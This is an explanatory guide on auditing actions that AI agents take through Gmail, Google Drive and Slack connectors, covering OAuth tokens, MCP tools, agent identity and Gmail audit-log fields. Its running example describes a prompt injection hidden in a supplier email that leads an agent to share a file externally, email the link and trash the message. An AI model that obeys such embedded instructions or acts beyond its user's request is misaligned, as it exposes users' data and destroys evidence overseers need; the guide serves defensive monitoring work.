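# Monitoring sensitive actions taken through AI agent connectors

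## Connectors and the actions that need watching

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking steps in other software, such as searching a mailbox or posting a message. A connector is the software link that lets the agent read from or act in a service. The relevant services here are Gmail, Google Drive (file storage) and Slack (workplace messaging). A connector uses existing access, usually that of the person who asked for the work and sometimes that of a service account, which belongs to software. In both cases, the service receives a properly authenticated request and carries it out.

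Many connector requests only search or read. Others send, share, delete or grant access, and an organisation may need to find those again later. Monitoring them involves picking them out of the logs and establishing why each one happened. Establishing why is much harder, because an agent that does what its user asked and an agent that follows an attacker's instruction can leave the same log entry under the same name.

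Suppose Dana asks an agent to summarise her unread supplier email and post the summary in Slack. One of the messages contains an instruction hidden from human readers. The agent writes the summary, but it also shares a Drive file with an outside address, emails the link to that address and moves the supplier's message to Trash. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads as data. Reading the supplier messages and posting the summary are sanctioned actions because Dana's request covers them. Her request does not cover sharing the file, emailing the link or moving the message to Trash.

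### From consent to API request

Before Dana's agent can do any of this, the application that runs it needs an identity with Google and her permission. It gets both through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one application to act in another without sharing a password. The developer registers the application and receives an OAuth client ID, which identifies it when it requests access. Google's *Manage OAuth Clients* compares the client ID and its accompanying secret to a username and password. The secret is for applications that run on a server, since those that run on a user's device can't keep one confidential.

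Dana then sees a consent screen listing the scopes, or named permissions, that the application wants, such as permission to read mail. If she agrees, Google issues an OAuth access token, a credential that lets the application act in her account within those scopes for about an hour. The application can also ask for a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens while Dana is away from her desk, so an agent can act in March on consent she gave in January. Google explains how to request a refresh token in its setup guide for agent connectors.

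Connectors often request broader scopes than the task needs. Veryfront, a platform with its own Gmail connector, requests a single scope that covers reading, drafting, sending and labelling mail and moving it to Trash. A user who only wants summaries still grants a token that can send mail.

Dana has to consent separately for Slack. Help Net Security's *Okta Cross App Access secures AI agents in the enterprise* (2025) reports the view of Okta, an identity-management company, that users approve each such integration by hand and their employer sees none of these approvals. Okta was launching a product to fix this. The claim that employers see none of the approvals is too strong for Google's services today, because administrators can look up OAuth events in a log.

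Once the consents are in place, the model can issue tool calls, which are structured requests that name an operation and its arguments. In one example from Google's setup guide, a user asks what Ariel said in her last email about the marketing plan. The agent calls one tool to search for Ariel's threads and another to fetch the latest one, then writes its answer. The user mentioned no tools, so the model chose the calls, their order and their arguments.

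Many connectors offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which AI applications discover and call the tools of a service. Anthropic developed it, as Techzine's *Google CLI simplifies Workspace for AI agents* notes, and other companies have since adopted it. The connector then takes the form of an MCP server, which Google's *MCP Reference* for Gmail describes as a proxy between the AI application and the service. The server turns the tool call into a request to the service's API (application programming interface, the set of requests that a service accepts from other software). Slightly shortened, the sample call in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for a Drive tool that lists who has access to a file looks like this:

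```
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN

{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_file_permissions",
    "arguments": { "fileId": "FILE_ID" }
  }
}
```

The service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes and Dana's own permissions allow the operation. If so, it carries out the request.

### What a valid token proves

The sample call has fields for the credential, the operation and the file, but none for the reason. Google can tell from the token that Dana once allowed this application to act for her, and that the application (or someone who has copied its token) is now asking for something within the limits she accepted. No check on the credential can establish whether Dana wanted this file shared with this address today.

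With older software, a valid request was decent evidence that a person had pressed a button, because the code behind the button did one predictable thing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* quotes Google's November 2026 statement that its conventional APIs suited "human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". With an agent, a valid token no longer implies intent, because a model turns the user's instructions into requests, and anything it reads along the way can change those requests.

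Attackers and agents also have similar patterns of access. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), an essay from a security vendor, describes breaches at the software companies Vercel and Composio in which intruders used a stolen OAuth token to read Gmail and Drive and then moved to other systems. The essay adds that AI agents increasingly use OAuth access in the same way, by design. Security vendors have an interest in raising alarm, but Dana's case supports this claim. An agent that reads a mailbox, opens a file and writes to an outside address may be doing its normal work.

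Use outside the expected context can reveal a stolen token. In SC Media's *Okta's new mission* (2025), Okta's Matt Immler says the company blocked a token stolen from the Drift chatbot for this reason. Prompt injection doesn't necessarily leave that clue, because the request to share Dana's file comes from her real application, with its real token, during a job she started.

### Four kinds of sensitive action

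A sensitive action is one that destroys data, exposes it to new people, communicates in someone's name or widens future access. Each kind occurs in all three services.

| Kind | Gmail | Google Drive | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying | Moving a message to Trash | Deleting a file | Deleting a message |
| Exposing | Forwarding a thread to an outside address | Sharing a file with an outside address | Posting a confidential figure in a channel that includes guests |
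| Speaking in someone's name | Sending an email | Commenting on a shared document | Posting a message as the user |
| Widening future access | Adding a rule that forwards new mail elsewhere | Adding a member to a shared drive | Installing an app that can read channels |

Exposing data and widening access are easy to confuse. Forwarding one email thread exposes what the thread contains now, whereas creating a forwarding rule widens access, because the rule keeps sending out new mail after the agent has finished. Some actions do both. When an agent adds someone to a shared drive, that person can open the files already there and any that colleagues add later.

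The kinds describe an action's effects, not whether anyone did wrong. Dana asked for the Slack summary, but posting it is still a sensitive action because the agent speaks in her name. Of the actions she did not ask for, sharing the file exposes it. In sending the email, the agent both speaks in her name and delivers the link. Moving the message to Trash counts as destruction even though she can restore it, and it also removes the best evidence from her inbox. How serious an action is also depends on details such as what the file contains.

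### Four explanations for one log entry

One entry in Drive's log records that Dana's account shared a file with an outside address. Assuming the log is correct, this could have happened in four ways.

Dana may have shared the file by hand, by opening it and typing the address into the sharing box. In that case no agent took part, although her account may have one connected.

The agent's action may have been authorized. If Dana had asked the agent to share the price list with a supplier's accountant, the entry would show it doing what she wanted. An approved policy can also authorize an action. For example, a standing rule might have the agent share each finished order form with the supplier concerned.

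An agent error is an unsanctioned action that no attacker caused. Dana might ask the agent to share the file with Ariel in finance, and the agent might pick the address of another Ariel, who works for a customer. The file is as exposed as it would be after an attack, but there is no attacker to look for.

An action may also be attacker-driven, meaning that an outsider brought it about. The outsider may have used prompt injection, stolen a token, or persuaded Dana to consent to a malicious application. In the last two cases, her own agent did nothing, and a search of its records would find no matching call.

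An organisation has to tell these explanations apart because each needs a different response. After an error, it withdraws the access and perhaps changes how the agent looks up names. After an injection, it also has to find out who else received the supplier's message and whose agent has read it. If access was stolen, it has to revoke the token, but that would do little about a hostile email still in a colleague's inbox.

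The boundaries are not always clear. Dana might approve the outside share in a confirmation box without reading it, in which case both she and the attacker would have contributed to it. The action is best counted as attacker-driven, because her request never covered it and an outsider supplied both the idea and the address. An investigator who has only the record of her approval would probably reach the opposite conclusion.

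### What Google's own connectors can do

How far the attack on Dana would get depends on the connector. Google now runs its own MCP servers for Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Drive. It made eight of them generally available on 24 November 2026, and from 1 February 2027 its terms require AI agents to use them or Google's command-line tool. Conventional applications may keep using the older APIs, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported objections from business customers and developers that the change could complicate building agents.

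For most developers, an agent using the standard Gmail server can draft email but not send it. In June 2026 Google's reference listed ten tools, which search and read threads, create and list drafts, and manage labels. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, found the same range of tools at the November release. Tools for sending, replying and forwarding exist, but according to Google's quota page, which Smith quotes, they "require partner access and aren't generally available". Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Gmail describes a drafting tool that accepts recipients, a subject and a body, but does not yet support attachments. In Dana's case, the attacker's email, including the link, would stay in her drafts folder until she noticed it or sent it herself.

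The setup guide also includes a scope for creating messages in Google Chat, Google's messaging service, so an agent could speak for someone there as well as by email.

Google's published material is unclear about whether agents can change Drive sharing. Google's *New* (2026), the post that opened a public preview in May, described the Drive server as offering "permissions management", but the `get_file_permissions` tool only lists who has access. The controls that Google announced in November require the user's confirmation before an agent modifies Drive sharing, which suggests that some agents can. An administrator can check by sending the server a `tools/list` request, which returns the current tools and their specifications. This is more reliable than any article because the lists change.

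Deletion needs similar care because an agent may be able to remove mail without a delete tool. The June list for Gmail had no such tool, but the same reference includes TRASH among the system labels that the labelling tools accept, so an agent can apparently put a message in Trash by labelling it. Google's setup guide also warns that AI applications with access to these servers can "read, modify, and delete data".

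Google relies on user confirmation for riskier operations, which Help Net Security lists as sending email, changing Drive sharing and making bulk edits. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) describes the email rule more narrowly, as covering mail to addresses outside the organisation. It adds that administrators set the policy and that audit logs record both the agent's actions and the user's approvals. To request confirmation, the server sends a form back to the AI application for the user to answer, but not every application can display one. Google's *MCP Reference* for Drive therefore gives one address for applications that can show the form and a fallback address that offers only tools that run without approval under the default policy. As a result, two agents using the Drive connector may be able to take different actions.

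Google also makes agents easier to tell apart from other software. If an application calls these servers on a user's behalf, its developer must mark the application's client ID as belonging to an AI-powered agent, and Google rejects requests from unmarked ones. This helps to separate Dana's own clicks from her agent's calls, but not the calls she wanted from those the hidden instruction produced, since all the agent's calls carry the same client ID.

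Other companies' connectors can do more. Veryfront's can send mail and move messages to Trash, but it cannot delete them permanently. Arcade's *Google Drive* describes a connector that shares files with named people, revokes their access and controls who can open a file by its link. Dana's agent has connectors with these broader capabilities, so it could carry out the hidden instruction in full.

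To reduce the risk of prompt injection, Google advises users not to have an agent process email or documents from unverified sources, and to review every action it takes. Dana would find it hard to avoid unverified sources because her task is to read mail from other companies, and a message from a genuine supplier's hijacked account would pass most checks on the sender.

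## Whose identity an agent's action carries

Each entry in a service log, the audit log of the service where an action takes effect, lists an actor, and an investigator usually starts from that name. The name may be Dana's or her agent's, depending on how her company gave the agent access. The agent can use her account with her consent, an administrator can let an application act as anyone in the company, or the agent can have its own account.

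### Delegated access

Dana's agent has delegated access, so it acts with her permissions through the token that Google issued when she consented. When it shares the file with the outside address, Drive's log records Dana as the actor. Google's *Drive log events* defines that field as the email address of the user who performed the action, although Dana only asked for a summary.

Two other fields give the application's name and OAuth client ID, though Google warns that not every event includes every field. Filtering the log by Dana's address alone returns the share the agent made along with the ones she made by hand. Adding the client ID to the filter separates them, but it can't connect the agent's share to the supplier summary.

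The word "delegated" can mislead here, because *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, reserves "delegation" for cases where the agent keeps an identity separate from the user's. It uses "impersonation" for cases where only the user's identity is visible to the service. Google's treatment of Dana's agent falls somewhere between the two, because the actor is Dana but the log can also name the application.

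A thief who copies Dana's access token can use it only within its scopes and only until it expires. A refresh token is more useful to a thief because it can be exchanged for new access tokens, but if the application runs on a server, the thief would normally need the client secret too. In both cases the thief can reach only what Dana can. A break-in at the company that runs the connector could be much worse, since that company may hold tokens for all its users.

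### Domain-wide delegation

Domain-wide delegation lets an application act for any user in an organisation without asking them. A super administrator enters the application's client ID in Google's admin console and lists the scopes it may use. The application, usually through a service account, can then name a user and get a token for that person's data. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* gives the example of an internal program that adds events to employees' calendars.

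The log again lists Dana as the actor, although Drive also has a field that marks this kind of impersonation. With ordinary delegated access, her name at least means that she once agreed to the application. Under domain-wide delegation, she may never have heard of it, so asking her about the entry probably wouldn't help an investigator.

A stolen credential is also far more dangerous. Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* explains that scopes restrict the types of data a service account can access but not which users it can impersonate. If the agent's service account may read and send mail, a thief can do both as Dana, as the finance director or as anyone else in the company. TechRepublic's *Google Workspace Security*, reporting research by the security company Hunters, adds that service account keys don't expire by default.

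A thief may not need an existing key. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a Google Cloud identity with the right permission could generate a token for a delegated user. An organisation therefore has to monitor both the agent and who can edit the cloud project behind it.

New grants are worth watching too. Hunters' *Google Workspace domain-wide-delegation on GCP Service Account* recommends searching the admin log for `AUTHORIZE_API_CLIENT_ACCESS` events, which appear when an administrator creates or changes such a grant. The event includes the OAuth client ID but not the service account's details, which an investigator has to find in Google Cloud's logs.

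Google advises against domain-wide delegation wherever user consent or direct use of a service account would do. Delegation appeals to a company with 500 employees because they don't each have to click through a consent screen. That convenience seems a poor reason to open every mailbox to an agent that reads email from strangers.

### An agent with its own account

Claude Tag, an Anthropic product in public beta, lets members of a Slack channel give work to the Claude model by mentioning it. In a channel, Claude normally acts under its own accounts. It posts to Slack as the Claude app, and in most other services it uses a service account that an administrator set up.

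Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for this. Agents increasingly keep working after the person who made the request has logged off, and several people in a channel may steer the same task, so it's unclear whose permissions should apply.

If a hidden instruction led Claude to share a Drive file while working in a channel, Drive's log would show Claude's service account as the actor, so nobody would mistake the share for one Dana made by hand. But the entry wouldn't show which channel member had asked for the work. According to Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done*, there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked".

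That matters less in Slack, where the request and Claude's reply sit in a thread that the channel can read. Code changes proposed on GitHub also link back to the thread. For a Drive share, the investigator has only a service account and the time of the share, and must work out which thread was active then. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also warns that connected services record Claude, not the employee, as the actor. It adds that Anthropic's log ties each task to a requester, but this conflicts with Anthropic's documentation.

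Anthropic lets administrators export network records, but these may not fill the gap. In July 2026 its documentation said that the export left out MCP traffic, so calls to MCP connectors would be missing. By December, Anthropic was describing the export as "best effort" and warning that a request can go through without leaving an entry. Its launch-month post had claimed a record of every network call made with the agent's credentials. The documentation is safer to rely on, so a missing entry shouldn't be taken as proof that the agent didn't make a request.

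Session transcripts are more useful because they include the prompts, Claude's responses, and its tool calls with their results. Only organisations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can get them, through the Compliance API.

To make credentials hard to steal through the model, Anthropic runs Claude in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not contain them. Anthropic explains that a proxy at the edge of the sandbox adds the right credential to each outgoing request. A hidden instruction therefore can't make Claude reveal a credential, but it can still make Claude send requests that use one.

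Someone who got the credential for the agent's account could reach everything the administrator had granted it. Anthropic tells administrators never to connect their own login, because everyone in the channels that use it would gain access to whatever the account can reach. Cleaning up is simpler than with personal accounts, since revoking the agent's identity ends its access everywhere.

### Personal connectors in shared channels

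In July 2026, the type of conversation determined which account Claude acted under. Anthropic said that Claude used only service accounts in shared channels, and the user's own account and connectors in one-to-one direct messages. According to that month's audit page, a connected service's log showed everything Claude did there under an account administrators already monitored.

By September, Claude could also use a member's own connectors in a channel at a limited number of organisations. Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* describes a prompt, visible only to that member, where they can allow the work, allow it with a review of every result, or refuse it. If members save their choice, later tasks start without the prompt. The work runs with the member's permissions, and the service records it under the member's name. The audit page from December includes this exception.

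If Dana asked for her supplier summary in a channel and approved her Gmail connector, the logs would show the Slack summary as coming from the Claude app, but an email that Claude sent through her connector as coming from Dana. A security team that had followed the July advice and watched only the service account would miss the email.

Other members of the channel and scheduled work can't use Dana's connectors. This limits who can act in her name, but it would not stop the hidden instruction, which arrives through her own mailbox while Claude is doing her task. Anthropic originally argued for agent accounts on the grounds that a channel could never become an indirect way into anyone's private documents, because no personal credentials were involved. That argument needs updating, since personal credentials are now sometimes involved.

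### Google Workspace Studio's attribution setting

Google has moved in the other direction with Workspace Studio, its no-code tool for building automations, called flows. A flow runs with its owner's identity, and until August 2026 its actions appeared under the owner's name. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced a beta setting, on by default, that attributes actions to the flow and shows the owner alongside it.

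The same update adds a flow identifier and the owner's details to audit events, such as those for Drive edits and sent email. Flows also now get only the permissions they need, instead of all of the owner's. An administrator who finds a suspicious event can go from it to a page for withdrawing that one flow's permissions, such as its access to Drive.

All of this applies only to newly created flows. If Dana's company built a flow in June to forward order forms, its emails still look like its owner's, while emails from an identical flow built in September are identified by the flow's own name. A search for flow identifiers would find only the September flow. Google plans to support existing flows later, but until then a company that wants complete records would have to rebuild its old flows.

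Google's *Manage flow attribution visibility (beta)* lists further exceptions. Some Workspace apps don't support the setting and always show the owner. An action that the owner reviews by hand may also appear under the owner's name. Administrators can require such a review for steps that share data outside the company, so the flow's name may be missing from the actions that most need monitoring.

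### Records that name both agent and user

*Composite identity*, from the software development platform GitLab, describes a token that belongs to the agent's service account and also contains the identity of the person who started the work. GitLab checks both identities before it grants access. If the user has the Maintainer role and the agent has the lesser Developer role, the agent works as a Developer. If the user can't open a project, the agent can't open it for them either, even if its own account could.

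GitLab's AI audit events follow the same pattern. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, the `author_id` field identifies the service account, and fields beginning with `human_author` identify the person. When a session uses a person's own token, its events identify only that person. GitLab stores these events only if an administrator turns storage on.

GitLab makes one deliberate exception by naming the human as the author when an agent proposes a code change for approval. It does this because many compliance rules forbid people from approving their own code. If the agent were named as the author, a developer could ask for a change and then approve it as an independent reviewer.

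Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, also names both parties. As Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* explains, the agent fills the ordinary user fields and the person who authorized it moves to separate "delegator" fields. This can catch out an investigator who searches for Dana in the usual way, because the results will leave out everything an agent did for her. The query has to cover both:

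```
(@usr.id:DANA_ID OR @delegator.id:DANA_ID)
```

Datadog is adding this to its own agents one at a time, and some actions still lack the fields. It does not distinguish other companies' agents, whose requests look like any other use of an API key. GitLab and Datadog have an advantage because each can build both the agent and the service that logs its actions. Dana's agent comes from one company and another stores her files, so the two companies would need a shared way to pass on both names.

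### The actor claim in a token

RFC 8693 provides one. Under this standard, an application can send an authorization server (the system that issues tokens) one token representing Dana and another representing the agent. The server may return a new token that names both. If it is a JSON Web Token, a common format made up of statements called claims, its contents might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
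  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "scope": "files.share",
  "act": { "sub": "supplier-mail-agent" }
}
```

The login server named in `iss` issued the token for the file service named in `aud`. The `sub` (subject) claim identifies Dana, whose access the token represents. The `act` (actor) claim identifies the agent using the token. Without `act`, the token would identify only Dana to the file service.

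If the agent hands the job to a second agent, the new token can nest one `act` claim inside another. The outermost claim identifies the agent acting now, and the inner ones identify the earlier actors. Jones and colleagues require the service to ignore the inner claims when deciding whether to allow a request, but an investigator could still use them to trace how the job reached the current agent.

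These tokens are normally signed, so the file service can verify that the login server issued this one for an agent acting for Dana. That evidence is useful later only if the service logs both Dana's name and the agent's. If it logs only `sub`, the action looks like Dana's own work, even if the service checked the whole token. The token will probably have expired by the time anyone investigates, and storing live tokens for investigations would create a new risk of theft.

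Even a complete log entry would leave some doubt about who made a request and why. Many of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a request made with a stolen token would also carry the agent's name. Like Dana's ordinary token, the agent's token also doesn't include the reason for the request.

Services don't yet have a consistent way to use it, either. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards define no common profile across token types for agents acting on people's behalf. That document is an individual's draft proposal, so organisations shouldn't assume that their services support it.

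### Clear attribution and shared permissions

The main objection to separate agent accounts is that they can give people access to data their own accounts can't open. Anthropic concedes in its June post that a channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if Claude has access in that channel. Similarly, a temporary worker in the purchasing channel might ask Claude for the terms of a confidential contract and get them. The file service would log a normal read by Claude's account, just as it would if the head of purchasing had asked.

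With delegated access, the temporary worker's agent would fail to open the contract because the worker can't open it. Using an agent account removes that protection, but the log shows more clearly who acted. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that everyone in the channel may also see the agent's answer.

Anthropic suggests limiting each channel's access to what its least-privileged member should have. On Enterprise plans, administrators can also restrict who may use Claude. But Anthropic also says the teams that get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start. These two pieces of advice are in tension, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the second.

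An agent account can also narrow access. If the agent acts through Dana's account, a hidden instruction can expose her whole mailbox and every file colleagues have shared with her, within the limits of the token's scopes. An account made for the purchasing channel could have access to only one folder, and the same attack would then expose much less, provided that the administrator had kept the account's access limited.

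Delegated access makes more sense for Dana's task, since the agent has to read her mailbox anyway and Google can log which application did it. Shared team work is better done under an agent's own account, because no single member's name would be accurate. GitLab checks both sets of permissions and records both names, which answers most of the objection, and Anthropic says it plans a similar check for Claude Tag. This approach can't help with scheduled work, which at GitLab runs without a human user, so the service account's role is the only limit.

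## What Gmail records

When Dana's agent emails the Drive link to the outside address, Google records the message in an audit log. Google uses one record format across Workspace, so an investigator who can read a Gmail record will also recognize the structure of a Drive record. But Gmail uses the format in an unusual way, so a search that works for Drive can miss the same kind of action in Gmail.

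### The common activity record

Administrators can search these records in Google's admin console, export them to BigQuery (Google's data warehouse), or fetch them with other software through the Reports API. Google added Gmail to the Reports API on 20 August 2025, so a monitoring script written before then won't collect Gmail events unless someone has updated it.

Google's *Admin SDK API . activities* describes the API's response format. The record of Dana's outgoing email might look like the example below, which uses invented values and shows the parameters as simple pairs, although the API nests them more deeply. The names of the message details follow Google's *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery*.

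```
{
  "id": {
    "applicationName": "gmail",
    "time": "2026-12-08T09:14:31Z",
    "uniqueQualifier": "48210"
  },
  "actor": {
    "email": "dana@example.com",
    "applicationInfo": {
      "applicationName": "Supplier Mail Agent",
      "oauthClientId": "AGENT_CLIENT_ID",
      "impersonation": false
    }
  },
  "ipAddress": "203.0.113.20",
  "events": [{
    "type": "delivery_type",
    "name": "delivery",
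    "parameters": {
      "mail_event_type": 1,
      "client_type": "API",
      "source": "dana@example.com",
      "destination": "files@outside.example",
      "subject": "Price list",
      "link_domain": "drive.google.com",
      "rfc2822_message_id": "<sent-71@example.com>"
    }
  }]
}
```

The `id` block gives the service and the time, with a qualifier to distinguish events with the same timestamp. The `actor` block gives the account and the application that acted for it. The `events` block describes the action with an event name and parameters.

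The IP address is weak evidence of who acted. Google warns that it may belong to a proxy or a virtual private network. If Dana's agent runs on its maker's servers, the address probably belongs to one of those servers. Google also leaves device details out of Gmail records, so an investigator can't use the records to check whether a request came from Dana's laptop.

The record has fields for the addresses, the subject, the names of attachments and the domains of any links, but not for the text of the email. In Dana's case, the link domain shows that the email linked to Google Drive, but not which file it linked to. An investigator can identify the file by opening the message, which requires extra privileges and a suitable edition of Workspace, or by looking in Drive's log for a share at about the same time.

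A program that collects Gmail records must give a start and end time no more than 30 days apart in each request, so searching the past quarter takes several requests. Google can notify a monitoring program of new activity in some services, including Drive, but it does not list Gmail among them, so the program has to check repeatedly for new Gmail records.

### One event name and many numbers

In Drive's log, an event's name describes the action, so an edit has the name `edit`. In Gmail's log, the name is always `delivery`, even when a user moves a message to Trash. A number called `mail_event_type` identifies the action. Google's *Gmail Activity Events* lists 35 of these numbers, and six matter most for monitoring agents:

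| Number | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message sent | The agent may have written in the user's name |
| 11 | Message autoforwarded by an account setting | A rule is passing on new mail |
| 13 | Message moved to Trash | The message has left the inbox, but the user can restore it |
| 27 | Message permanently deleted | The user can no longer restore the message from Trash |
| 33 | Message accessed by an application for a user | Software has read the user's mail |
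| 34 | Delegate granted | Another person can now use the mailbox |

An alert for the event name `delivery` would fire on everything that happens in Gmail, so a search has to filter on the number. These request parameters would find the messages that left Dana's inbox for Trash in the first days of December:

```
userKey=dana@example.com
applicationName=gmail
startTime=2026-12-01T00:00:00Z
endTime=2026-12-09T00:00:00Z
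filters=event_info.mail_event_type==13
```

The same number can mean different things in the Reports API and the BigQuery export. In the Reports API, 34 means that a user has granted a delegate access, but in the export, according to Google's schema, it means that Gmail rejected or slowed a message because too much mail was arriving. The export records a new delegate as action 26, in a separate field for what happens to mail after delivery. If a security team copied a new-delegate alert from the Reports API to BigQuery without changing the number, the alert would fire on busy mailboxes and miss new delegates.

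"Delegate" has a narrower meaning in Gmail than in "delegated access". It means a person who can use someone else's mailbox, such as an assistant who answers a director's email. Gmail's log has a field for the delegate's address, but a search of that field wouldn't find Dana's agent because the agent uses an OAuth token.

Number 10 marks the first time a user forwards a message, so a search for it may miss an agent forwarding the same message to a second address. A search for number 1 with an outside recipient is safer because each forwarded copy is also a sent message.

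Number 29 (message saved as draft) is also worth monitoring, because most agents that use Google's own Gmail connector can't send email. A draft addressed to a stranger would be an early warning of an attack like the one on Dana. An alert on every draft would be useless, though, in an organisation where people also write their own email.

Number 33 could help investigators explain an action as well as find it. If the log showed that the agent opened the supplier's message a few seconds before it shared the file, they would have reason to suspect prompt injection. But the documentation does not make it entirely clear which applications produce the event. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced an event for accessed message content when Gemini, Google's own AI assistant, reads a user's mail, but did not announce the same for other companies' agents. The description of number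 33 is broad enough to include them, so an organisation should test this by asking its agent to read a known message and then searching for the event.

### How the log identifies software

Several fields can show that software took an action. The first is the client type, which distinguishes Gmail's website and mobile apps from older mail programs and from the API. An email Dana writes in her browser has the client type `WEB`, while one her agent sends through the Gmail API should have `API`. The `API` value doesn't identify an AI agent, because a customer database or a newsletter program may send mail through the same API.

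Google's *Gmail log events*, the help page for administrators, describes the fields that narrow it down:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Actor application name | The name of the application that acted |
| Actor OAuth client ID | The identifier of a third-party application |
| Impersonation | Whether the application was impersonating a user |
| By an agent | Whether a flow or an agent took the action |
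| Agent info | The ID and name of the flow, and the product it runs in |

The impersonation field helps to find applications that use domain-wide delegation. The two agent fields may not help to find Dana's agent, because Google defines them as the ID and name of a flow, and the only product it gives as an example is Workspace Studio.

Google's *AgentAttributionInfo* describes the underlying format, which has fields for an agent's type, ID, name and owner and doesn't limit them to Studio. Google could use these fields for any agent it recognises. It already makes developers mark the client IDs of agents that call its own connectors, but its description of the Gmail log doesn't connect that mark to either agent field. Unless a test shows otherwise, a security team should assume that both fields may be empty or false for a third-party agent.

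That leaves the client ID as the most dependable way to find Dana's agent, with the application name as a helpful label. The Reports API can filter on it directly:

```
applicationInfoFilter=oAuthClientId="AGENT_CLIENT_ID"
```

To use the filter, an organisation needs its own list of the client IDs that belong to agents, and has to update it whenever it approves a new connector. Without the list, someone reading the record of Dana's outgoing email would see an unfamiliar client ID and no sign that a language model chose the recipient.

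Even with a complete list, the client ID may not distinguish an agent's actions from those of the rest of its application. If an application has a button for sending a newsletter and an assistant that answers email, both may use the same client ID.

### Agent details for sent email

Google makes both Studio and Gmail, so email sent by a Studio flow should be easier to trace, but Google's two published statements about this case seem to conflict. In its August 2026 announcement, Google promised flow details in the audit events for "emails sent in Gmail". On the help page for the Gmail log, it states that "Gmail does not support agent context in Message Delivery events".

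The note probably doesn't cover every Gmail event, even though the API names them all `delivery`. Google lists the agent fields on the same help page, and they would serve no purpose if no Gmail event could use them.

The note probably refers only to records of a message's transport. One email can produce several of these on its way through Google's servers. Google's schema has separate codes for when Gmail accepts a message and prepares it for delivery, when an outgoing server sends it on, and when it bounces. These steps are much the same whether a person or a flow wrote the message.

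The schema also has a field called `send_initiated`, which looks newer. It covers events before delivery, when a user sends a message through Gmail's website, its mobile app, the Gmail API or Workspace Studio. If Google attaches the flow's details at this point, both statements are correct, because the flow would be identified in the record of the send request but not in the later records of the message's transport.

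This explanation fits the documents, but Google doesn't confirm it. The schema's description of `send_initiated` doesn't mention agent details. It is also possible that, when Google wrote the note, Gmail could not yet record what the August announcement said the events "will include".

The difference matters because it isn't clear whether number 1, "message sent", counts as a delivery event. If it does, a search for sent messages where "By an agent" is true would miss the email that flows send, and an administrator might conclude from the empty result that no flow had sent any. An administrator can settle this for their organisation by creating a new flow, having it email a test address, and looking up every record with that email's message ID. The flow has to be new because Google doesn't yet add these details for older ones.

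Until someone has run that test, it is safer to search by sender, recipient and time, and to treat the agent fields as supplementary. Studio's own log also records when someone changes a flow's configuration and when the flow runs, so an investigator can look there for a run that coincides with the email.

None of this helps with Dana's outgoing email, because both statements concern Google's own flows and her agent comes from another company. The illustrative record above therefore has no agent fields, but it includes the application's name and client ID on the assumption that Google fills them in. An organisation should check this by sending a test email through each connector it approves, because without those two values only the client type would distinguish the agent's email from one Dana wrote in her browser.

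### What remains after a message is deleted

The agent's last unrequested action was to move the supplier's message to Trash. An illustrative record of it, again with invented values and simplified parameters, might be:

```
{
  "id": {
    "applicationName": "gmail",
    "time": "2026-12-08T09:14:36Z",
    "uniqueQualifier": "48233"
  },
  "actor": {
    "email": "dana@example.com",
    "applicationInfo": {
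      "applicationName": "Supplier Mail Agent",
      "oauthClientId": "AGENT_CLIENT_ID",
      "impersonation": false
    }
  },
  "events": [{
    "type": "delivery_type",
    "name": "delivery",
    "parameters": {
      "mail_event_type": 13,
      "client_type": "API",
      "source": "orders@supplier.example",
      "destination": "dana@example.com",
      "subject": "December delivery dates",
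      "rfc2822_message_id": "<dec-4402@supplier.example>"
    }
  }]
}
```

The source is now the supplier and the destination is Dana, because those fields describe the message, not the action. A reader who mistakes the source for the actor would conclude that the supplier deleted something from Dana's mailbox. The actor block shows that the request came through her account and her agent's client ID.

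The message ID is the most useful value in this record. It should match the ID in the record of the message's arrival (number 2), so an investigator can see when the supplier's email reached Dana. The email the agent sent was a different message, so it has a different ID. This record and the record of the sent email share an account and a client ID and are five seconds apart, but neither contains an ID for the job that produced them.

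Google warns that administrators can search only for data in messages that are still in the mailbox or in Trash. It doesn't say how much disappears when a message is permanently deleted. The log has an event number for permanent deletion, which suggests that some record of the deletion survives, but administrators may not be able to search for the message's subject line or attachments.

The hidden instruction is even easier to lose, because the log never contained the body of the supplier's email. An investigator who wants to read the instruction needs the message itself or another copy of what the agent read. If the agent had permanently deleted the message, number 27 would show the deletion, but nothing in the log would show what the message had told the agent to do.

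Exporting the Gmail log to BigQuery gives an organisation some protection, because the exported rows can include the sender, the subject, the message ID and a hash of each attachment. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, which lets an investigator recognise the same attachment in another mailbox. The export does not include the email's text, so it can help to trace who received the message but not to prove what it said.

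### Forwarding rules and filters

The best time to notice a forwarding rule is when someone creates it, but Gmail records number 11 only when an account setting forwards a message. By then, at least one message has gone to the new address.

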